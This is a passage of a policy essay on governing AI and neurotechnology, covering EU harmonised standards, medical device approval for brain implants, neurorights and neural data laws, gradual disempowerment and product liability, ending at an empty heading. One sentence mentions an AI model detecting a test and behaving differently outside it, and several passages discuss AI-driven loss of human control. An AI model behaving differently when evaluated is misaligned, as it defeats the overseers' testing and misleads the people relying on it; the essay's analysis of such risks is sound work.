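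The EU's highest court ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the European Commission must monitor their development closely. The Commission accepted this duty in its reply to the Ombudsman. Seven of its officials attend the AI committee as observers without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission said it could not interfere with technical content that met the legal conditions. So if a draft would comply with the law under either of two fairness measures, the experts choose between them.

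In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission, according to the published record of the inquiry. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that she had still asked the Commission for more openness. More openness would let outsiders see whose judgement a standard reflects, but it would not make that judgement technical.

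### Implants, stimulators and headbands

The product-safety approach, like risk assessment, suits brain implants better than language models. In the United States, a company generally needs premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a permanent brain implant. It submits bench tests, animal studies and clinical trials to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA's 2021 guidance on brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputations covers topics such as tissue damage from materials and the reliability of the electronics.

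Devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market can take a shorter route. In 2025 Precision Neuroscience used it for a thin film of electrodes that may stay on the surface of the brain for up to 30 days.

In the EU, a notified body, usually a private company, audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file and clinical evidence. Harmonised standards support many of the tests. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) updated the list of these standards for neurosurgical implants, biological evaluation and clinical investigations, among other subjects. The ISO standards with "neurosurgical implants" in their titles cover passive devices, such as tubes that drain fluid from the brain. Implanted stimulators have a separate standard, ISO 14708-3. The European Commission revised the list again in June 2026, and DQS's *Updated EU harmonised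 standards under MDR* reports new or amended entries for medical electrical equipment and biological evaluation.

Second Sight's retinal implant received European approval in 2011 and American approval in 2013. The American approval came under an exemption for rare conditions, which requires evidence of probable benefit instead of proof of effectiveness. Neither approval required a plan for repairs if the company ran out of money. Since January 2025, manufacturers in the EU have in most cases had to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a device whose absence could cause serious harm. The warning gives hospitals time to look for alternatives, but it does not oblige anyone to maintain implants that patients already have.

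Some companies claim that their headsets, which pass a weak current through the skull, improve concentration. Although these headsets have no medical purpose, the EU put them in its highest risk class for medical devices in 2022, with transition periods that run as late as 2029 for some existing products. Because there is no medical benefit to weigh against the risk, the manufacturer must show that the device presents either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk.

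The detailed EU specifications for these stimulators are a counterexample to the OECD argument. Manufacturers must consider psychological risks, the effects of repeated stimulation and cognitive side effects in the short, medium and long term. These include the possible weakening of one ability when another is strengthened. A technical rule can therefore require manufacturers to examine slow and unfamiliar effects, but without decades of data, a manufacturer may comply by carefully analysing weak evidence.

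In the EU, a headband that only records brain activity for meditation or relaxation comes under general consumer safety law, like a gaming headset. In the United States, the FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products that make only "general wellness" claims. Its guidance has given a stimulator sold to improve memory as an example that is not low-risk, because of the danger from its electrical current. The recording headband would be a medical device if the seller claimed that it detected epileptic seizures.

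| Product | Outside check before sale | What the evidence covers | What falls outside the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant, United States | FDA | Safety and effectiveness for a stated medical use | Repairs if the maker fails; later lawful uses of recordings |
| Brain implant, EU | Notified body | Safety, performance and clinical benefit | Repairs if the maker fails; later lawful uses of recordings |
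| Non-medical brain stimulator, EU | Notified body | Safety and performance, including cognitive side effects | Pressure on students or workers to use one because others do |
| Wellness headband, EU and United States | Usually none | Mainly electrical, battery and radio safety | Whether it measures relaxation; what years of recordings could reveal |

Other laws cover some of the questions that product standards leave out. Data protection rules apply to brain recordings, and consumer authorities can act against false advertising. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which would probably stop an employer from using headbands to monitor staff moods. But these rules govern what people do with a device once it is made, and a buyer can't learn from a product test whether people will follow them.

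Implants that use AI to decode brain signals may soon face two sets of product rules, since the AI Act's requirements for regulated products apply from August 2028. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) obliges the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both at once, and allows limits on AI Act requirements where another product law already gives equal protection. Such limits would spare implant makers duplicate safety tests, but could weaken the protection of rights if officials accepted a medical test as a substitute for a requirement that protects them.

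### Standards without a fixed product

Defenders of standards respond to the problem of changing products by citing standards for how a company works. Under EN 18286, a provider needs procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reports and monitoring after sale, whatever its AI system does. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) notes that companies in any sector can apply it. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that a company can put in place and an auditor can check. When the model changes, the same procedures still apply and the company repeats the tests.

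Medical regulators already rely on this approach. In February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its own quality-system rules with ISO 13485, an international standard that EU manufacturers also use. Some evidence from other fields suggests that management standards change behaviour. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American factories with certified environmental management systems had reduced their pollution more than similar factories without them.

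A good procedure can still lead to a bad product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants under a quality system approved by the notified body TÜV Rheinland. It filled many of them with industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the company's implants. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An honest AI company can also follow its testing procedure perfectly and still release a bad product, for example if the model can detect the test and may behave differently outside it.

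Process standards work best alongside some limit on results. A hospital needs to know both that the maker of an AI system investigates errors and how many errors the system makes.

CEN and CENELEC published the draft of EN 18286 for comment in October 2025, more than two years before the first high-risk duties apply, so companies could build their procedures around it while their products were still in development. A draft is also easier to correct than a finished standard that a whole industry depends on.

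Early standards can preserve mistakes. The original Wi-Fi standard of 1997 included an encryption method called WEP. Cryptographers published a practical attack on it in 2001, but the American retailer TJX was still using WEP in 2005, when hackers began stealing the details of tens of millions of payment cards. By then, shops had already bought equipment with the flaw.

This risk is smaller when a standard does not specify the technique. A standard for brain implants could require makers to document the connectors and data formats that repairers need, without prescribing how the implants read or stimulate neurons. Engineers could then keep improving the electrodes.

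## Fundamental and diffuse effects

A product standard applies to one product at a time, and writing one requires knowing what counts as damage. Some of the effects in the OECD argument meet neither condition. A diffuse effect reaches many people and comes from many small contributions, none significant alone. A fundamental effect, such as a loss of agency or a shift in who holds power, changes the basis for judging other harms.

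| | Diffuse | Not diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fundamental** | People gradually losing influence over the economy and government | One patient's altered sense of self |
| **Not fundamental** | Slightly worse air | A burn from a faulty plug |

Slightly worse air has millions of causes, but doctors agree that it damages lungs and can measure how much. In the patient's case, the device is the only cause, but it is hard to judge whether she is better off. If the device has changed what she wants, asking her may not settle the matter, because her answer may be a result of that change.

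### Small contributions and small decisions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the dial on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the effect of any one turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

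Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his example, each "harmless torturer" adds 1 unit of pain to each of 1,000 victims. If full pain is 1,000 units, each torturer causes as much pain in total as someone who tortures one person outright. The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubted in 2011 that contributions can be imperceptible. If a victim feels fine at zero and is in agony at 1,000, some added unit must change what the victim would report, and each torturer risks adding that unit.

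A regulator who tested each of the thousand buttons separately for noticeable harm would approve them all. The remedy is to limit the total, as governments sometimes do. Since 1996, US law has required the EPA to assess the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Risk assessment can therefore handle a diffuse effect if the contributions can be measured in the same unit, but nobody has a unit for the dependence that each new chatbot adds.

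The economist Alfred Kahn described a different problem in 1966, which he called the tyranny of small decisions. Ithaca, in New York State, had lost its passenger railway because travellers usually preferred cars, buses and planes. But the train was the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, and residents never had a chance to pay for keeping that option. Suppose 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year, and the railway was losing $150,000. Keeping it would have been worth $50,000 a year more than it cost, but each ticket sale reflected only that day's journey. (People may also exaggerate what they would pay when nobody is collecting the money.)

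A regulator in Parfit's example could find the harm by adding up the contributions, but this would not work for Ithaca's cars, buses and planes, since each vehicle might be perfectly safe. Someone would have had to ask the residents to make the choice as a whole.

### Structural risk

Analysts often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Some historians think that railways helped cause the First World War in this way. On this view, the trains worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Other historians dispute this.

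AI could have a similar effect if it made nuclear submarines easier to find. A government that feared losing its weapons would be under pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Changing the behaviour of one engineer or one criminal would do little to reduce this kind of risk.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The crash was both an accident and a result of incentives, so structural risk is more useful as an extra question for investigators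 than as a separate class of harm. A product rule against disabling the brake could have prevented this death, but product rules would not remove the pressure on a government that could no longer hide its submarines.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how many small decisions to adopt AI could leave humanity without power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

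If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not. Wages will shrink as a share of income, and consumers will have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes these changes harder to reverse.

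In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over decisions, and in the severe version they cannot afford land, energy or food. Neither requires an AI system to malfunction or seize power.

Competition could produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose each of ten firms can save $5 million by replacing staff with AI. Each time one does so, each of the ten loses $1 million in sales because the former staff have less to spend. A firm is therefore $4 million better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves $5 million and loses $10 million in sales. The result could be different if automation made goods cheaper or created new jobs.

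Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, people would interpret what was happening and organise against it, perhaps causing a major social conflict before AI had taken over much of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, as economic power spreads into politics and culture. The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works while the strikers are hard to replace, so resistance has to come before AI makes workers easy to replace.

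Oil-rich countries offer some evidence on whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect when they followed countries over a much longer period. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them.

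*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort to manage a gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs. This is a problem for the OECD argument for earlier intervention, because a developer cannot remove from one model an effect that comes from everybody's use of all models.

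### Evidence on skills, jobs and suppliers

Some effects on skills are easy to measure. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils. An AI tutor that could give direct answers improved pupils' practice work in mathematics, but after the researchers removed it, these pupils scored about 17 per cent lower in an exam than pupils who had never used AI. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints prepared with teachers' help, largely avoided this loss. A test before sale could therefore have detected the harm, and a design change could have reduced it.

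Experienced doctors may lose skills too. A 2025 Polish study examined clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the clinics or their patients may explain part of the drop.

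The evidence on jobs is less clear. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. If employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, this could be another example of Kahn's small decisions, since no single employer decides whether the country will have enough experienced staff in 20 years.

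Power over the technology is also concentrated. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, reported in 2025 that a few suppliers dominate the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, and that users have few alternatives. This is evidence that users depend on a few companies, which may concentrate power among fewer people without transferring it to AI.

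These findings support separate steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but do not show that the steps will combine into a permanent loss of human influence. Governments could monitor some of the steps with statistics they already collect, such as labour's share of income. Incident databases are less suitable. In 2025, the OECD's monitor recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards from media reports, but a newspaper would not report a slow loss of skill as an event.

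### Personality and agency after deep brain stimulation

Agency is a person's ability to choose their own actions and recognise them as their own. Among neurotechnologies that might alter agency, deep brain stimulation has been in use the longest. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest.

In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man who was treated with deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on he could move but was manic, and with it off he was rational but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he decided to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. A risk assessment would record the mania as harm to his health, but it could not determine whether he should make the choice with the stimulator on or off.

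French researchers reported in 2006 on 29 people with Parkinson's whom they had interviewed before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. Most could move much better, yet 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. With so few patients, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The study also had no comparison group, so the feelings may have had other causes. Parkinson's itself alters mood, and doctors often reduce patients' drugs after surgery, which can cause apathy.

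The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues think ethicists have overstated the effect. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that discussion of changes to personality, identity and agency had grown much faster than the first-hand evidence. Many of the reports concerned single cases. A German randomised trial of 123 patients, published in 2008, is also fairly reassuring. After six months, patients with stimulators did worse on some tasks, such as listing words, but their overall mental ability had not declined and they were less anxious.

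The trial did not measure whether patients still felt like themselves, so it does not refute the French interviews. Gilbert and colleagues still regarded the reported changes as a serious ethical concern. It remains uncertain how common the changes are, and patients do not always consider them harmful. In interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some said it had made them more themselves.

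### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

Mental privacy is a person's control over what others can learn about their thoughts, feelings and intentions. *Cognitive frontiers* recounts that since 2017 scholars and campaigners have proposed many "neurorights" to protect it, along with rights to identity and agency. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and whatever can be learned from it.

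Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, brought a case against Emotiv, a San Francisco company whose Insight headset records brain activity through the scalp. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) reports that Girardi could not export his recordings from the company's cloud because he had no paid account. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms, that the research data were anonymous, and that it complied with Chilean and EU law.

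On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It found that storing and commercialising the data had violated his mental integrity and privacy. It also told the health and customs authorities to ensure that the headset complied with Chilean law. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. The constitutional right therefore protected Girardi where medical safety rules did not apply, and he did not have to suffer an injury first.

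Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that the ruling dealt most clearly with stored recordings and did not settle how the law should treat the scores and profiles that software derives from them. No regulator is clearly responsible for checking such products in advance. A bill to fill in the details had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026, and *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* describes it as stalled. In November 2026, Chile's Congress postponed the country's new data protection law until October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026).

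Chile may not have needed a new right. *Neurorights*, a comparison of reforms in the global south, describes a dispute over whether existing protections for privacy, mental integrity and personal data would be enough. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) quotes the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who helped draft the Chilean amendment, calling some of the criticism "poorly informed". The ruling does not settle the dispute because the court relied on both mental integrity and privacy.

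### Neural data laws and UNESCO's recommendation

Colorado passed the first American state law on neural data in 2024, and California followed months later. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports that Connecticut and Montana joined them in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, and that a Delaware bill had passed but was unsigned. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data.

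The state laws differ in which neural data they cover. Colorado's definition includes signals from nerves throughout the body (Constangy, *Colorado amends its privacy act by adding protection for neural data*), while Connecticut's includes only signals from the central nervous system (Future of Privacy Forum, *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*). But according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), Colorado protects only data used for identification. A company that recorded brain waves to estimate people's concentration, and never to identify them, might therefore fall outside Colorado's rules.

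Of the first four states to pass brain data privacy laws, Montana has the strictest consent rules. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that a company there often needs separate consent for each purpose and each third party. Consent is still a weak protection when nobody knows what the data will reveal. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asking what a company could read in five years from data it collects today.

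The laws mostly protect neural recordings rather than regulate the software that interprets them. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is insufficient. An employer may also be able to infer stress from a worker's heart rate or eye movements, without measuring brain activity.

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation with a wider scope, which covers heart rate, eye movements and other data when they can reveal mental states. According to UNESCO's summary, governments should make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary and give workers and their representatives a share in the decision to use it. They should also prevent its use to improve the performance of healthy children.

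The recommendation is not binding. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests it could influence later laws but says how far governments will act on it remains to be seen. California has since adopted its own rules on collecting neural data through AI surveillance at work, according to Morrison & Foerster's *California Breaks New Ground in Regulating Neural Data Collection* (2026).

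Individual consent can fail to protect privacy in workplaces. Suppose a haulage company gives ten drivers headbands that score their alertness from 1 to 10, and each driver may keep the score private. The company assumes that anyone who refuses to share has the average score of those who refuse. At first that average is 5.5, so the drivers with scores of 6 or more share theirs. The average of the rest falls to 3, and the drivers with 4 and 5 share. The average then falls to 2, and the driver with 3 shares. It falls again to 1.5, and the driver with 2 shares. Only the least alert driver now refuses, and the company can work out that score too.

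Every driver has freely consented or refused, yet none has any privacy left. Rights such as Girardi's work well when one person objects to what one company has done, but they are less effective against a diffuse effect, in which the consequences of refusing depend on other people's choices. Letting the drivers decide collectively, as UNESCO recommends, would address this problem more directly than improving the consent form.

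### Safety questions and political questions

Critics could accept all this and still consider the OECD's criticism of the instruments unfair. Who holds power, how much privacy workers deserve and who gains from automation are ordinary political questions, which parliaments answer through tax, labour and constitutional law. Failing to address inequality does not make a plug standard defective, and engineers who test products have no mandate to block a chatbot because it might weaken trade unions.

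The critics are right about who should decide. Chile's court could rely on a protection for brain activity because elected politicians had put it in the constitution. Safety tests leave questions of agency open, which is therefore a reason to have other institutions as well, but only weak evidence that the tests have failed. This view is compatible with the OECD's position that values should be "actively debated" at every stage, from policy design to deployment.

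But legislators can turn a political question into a routine procedure. Concentrated economic power was a fiercely contested political issue in the United States before Congress passed the Clayton Act in 1914, which prohibited mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Since 1976 companies have had to notify the authorities of large mergers in advance, and officials judge them case by case, partly using numerical measures of concentration. Politicians still decide what the law protects, without having to debate every merger.

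Politicians can also pass a political question to a technical body without answering it, as the EU did when it left the fairness of AI systems to CEN and CENELEC. A company can then present compliance with their standards as proof that its system is fair.

The argument for leaving the matter to ordinary politics is weakest for gradual disempowerment, because it assumes that voters will still be able to correct a mistake. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose that ability. The Dutch doctors faced a similar difficulty and asked their patient to choose while the stimulator was off. A country cannot switch AI off to hold a vote, so it would have to decide which powers people must keep before governments and employers stop depending on them.

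## Liability for long-delayed and widespread harm

Defenders of liability argue that a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them while it is still designing the product, even though liability seems to act later than the other three instruments.

### Deterrence before harm

Suppose a company that makes surgical robots can spend $5 million on a sensor that cuts the chance of a $200 million accident from 10 to 5 per cent. On average the sensor prevents $10 million of harm. If the company is strictly liable, it saves that money, so it buys the sensor. Under a fault rule, the company also has a reason to buy it, because a court would probably find it careless for leaving the sensor out. No regulator needs to know that the sensor exists. An insurer can make the incentive more immediate by charging companies without the sensor a higher premium every year.

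Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes a study of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, which found that a greater risk of product liability led them to invest more in safety unless their insurance costs were exceptionally high. In a later study, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability, compared with other states. Doctors there probably had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes, because they had less to fear from lawsuits.

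Bad publicity can have a similar effect without liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. Investigators found that the scanners' makers had broken no rules, and courts cleared them. Yet patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled over the next few years, relative to other technology in the field. Hospitals and patients could see this harm and demand safer scanners, but buyers have less reason to demand protection for other people.

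Liability can also deter the wrong companies. In the late 1980s some jaw implants failed and their maker, Vitek, went bankrupt. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers also withdrew. Implant patenting fell about 35 per cent relative to patenting of other medical devices.

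Like DuPont, a developer of general-purpose AI sells one input to thousands of markets and cannot easily tell which customers are careful. If courts made it pay for every hospital's mistakes, it might stop selling to hospitals, including careful ones. Makers of brain implants could lose their suppliers too. According to an executive at the device company Medtronic, some chip manufacturers refused to supply implant makers at all in the 1990s.

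Liability is a weaker deterrent when harm takes decades to appear. A company that expects a 10 per cent annual return will treat $1 billion of damages in 20 years as a cost of about $150 million today. The managers who rejected a safeguard may have retired by then.

### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

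Liability has an advantage when companies know more than regulators, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. AI developers usually know more because they see the training data, internal tests and users' conversations, and they can limit what outside assessors publish, as Anthropic did with METR. The gap is smaller for brain implants because manufacturers have to give regulators their trial results. But even the company can know too little to choose good precautions. If nobody understands how years of chatbot use affect people's judgement, a developer that fears a lawsuit still won't know what to change.

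The type of liability also affects how hard companies look for risks. Under a fault rule, an internal report describing a danger may later become evidence that the company ignored it, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it benefits from finding the problem early.

Many victims never sue. Rose-Ackerman cites research showing that only one in ten injuries caused by medical malpractice led to a lawsuit. She favours regulation where each victim loses little or where nobody can trace the harm to one source. Most diffuse harms meet at least one of these conditions. Delay makes tracing harder. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later and could not find out which of about 200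 companies had made the pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed women in this position to claim damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

Dividing damages by market share worked for the pills because they had the same formula and cancer is a recognised injury. It would not help a graduate who cannot find a first job because thousands of employers have adopted AI. AI models differ from one another, and a court would not recognise the graduate's loss as an injury.

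National borders also complicate liability. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer must pay anything.

AI's technical opacity is a less serious obstacle to liability than it may seem. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can infer fault from the circumstances. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can conclude that something was wrong with the software without understanding how it works.

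Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation when accidents are rare. A regulator would have to examine thousands of uses of an AI model, most of them harmless, whereas courts deal only with the few that go wrong. Rose-Ackerman therefore considers lawsuits better suited to very unlikely events. The saving disappears when thousands of people suffer similar injuries and courts have to hear similar evidence repeatedly. It also matters little for a catastrophe so large that the company responsible could not pay for it.

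### Losses larger than the company

Ability to pay limits deterrence because a company cannot lose more than it has. What it expects to pay is roughly:

chance of harm × chance of being sued successfully × (the loss or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $10 billion and is certain to lose in court, it expects to pay only $100 million, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. A $1 billion safeguard that removes the whole risk would be worth ten times its price to society, but the company would not buy it to avoid an expected payment of $100 million.

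In this example, the safeguard pays for itself only if the company is worth more than $100 billion. Investors have valued the largest AI developers at several times that amount, so the problem is less severe for them than for a small company that modifies an open model. However, much of an AI company's value comes from expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before the victims collected anything, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be alive to bring a claim.

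Long delays increase the chance that a company will be unable to pay. Johns-Manville sold asbestos for decades, and the diseases it caused often took 20 to 50 years to develop. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,000 lawsuits against it. Since 1995 the trust that took over its debts to victims has paid 10 per cent or less of the value of each claim, because it must keep money for people who have yet to fall ill.

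Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about risk, and liability deters too weakly because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay full damages. A regulator that knew about a $1 billion safeguard could require it, while liability would encourage the company to prevent smaller accidents the regulator had not foreseen.

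### The revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 law continues to apply to earlier products.

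The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or on the developer's servers. A free service is covered if the company supplies it commercially, but open-source software that volunteers share outside any business is not. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

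A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Only people can claim, not companies. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the losses from AI agents. Under the directive, the seller of an agent would have to compensate people for injuries the agent caused, but not for purely financial losses.

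Claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a relevant safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned. In very complex cases, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The manufacturer can challenge each of these presumptions.

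A manufacturer is usually not liable for defects that arise after sale, unless they come from software it still controls, such as an update. This exception suits hosted models, because developers can change them every day.

The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Member states may keep existing rules that remove this defence, and may add new ones for specific types of product. Finland and Luxembourg rejected the defence entirely under the 1985 law.

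This defence protects companies in what Stirling calls a state of ignorance, where some possible outcomes are unknown. If a brain stimulator caused a disorder that no scientist could have detected at the time, the patient might have to bear the loss. The position is less clear for AI. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A developer might reply that nobody could have discovered the particular fault. But if judges treated the unpredictability itself as the defect, the defence would usually fail, because language models are well known to be unpredictable.

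Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A major modification, including one caused by an AI system's continued learning, restarts this period. National law cannot cap the damages.

### Harms outside the directive

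The 25-year limit shows that legislators did consider delayed harm. The types of damage they left out matter more for the OECD argument.

| Harm | Can the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue damage that appears 20 years after implantation | Yes, if the implant was defective and someone could have discovered the defect | The limit for slow injuries is 25 years |
| The same damage after 30 years | No | The claim has expired |
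| Severe depression caused by a chatbot | Possibly | Psychological injury counts, but the chatbot must be defective |
| Savings lost through an AI agent's mistake | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Misuse of brain recordings | No | A breach of privacy does not count by itself |
| Doctors' loss of skill after years of using AI | No | Nobody has suffered a recognised injury |
| People's gradual loss of influence over government | No | There is no recognised injury and no single defective product |

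Other laws fill some of the gaps. EU data protection law provides compensation for misuse of personal data, which would include most brain recordings, and victims of discrimination can sue under equality law. Neither covers the last two harms in the table, loss of skill and loss of political influence. Lawmakers could declare a loss of skill to be an injury, but a court would still have to decide how much of it came from AI and which of several companies should pay. For a loss of political influence, the court would also have to put a monetary value on something that people do not buy or sell.

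### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims for harm involving AI, such as discrimination by a hiring system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

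On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be liable in the same way as the charger's maker. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act.

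Kokalari's argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the people the company harmed. The dispute also does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

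Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the development and testing of AI. Under the new product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service (meaning commercial use in the EU). The directive might therefore not cover damage that an unreleased model causes during a test.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

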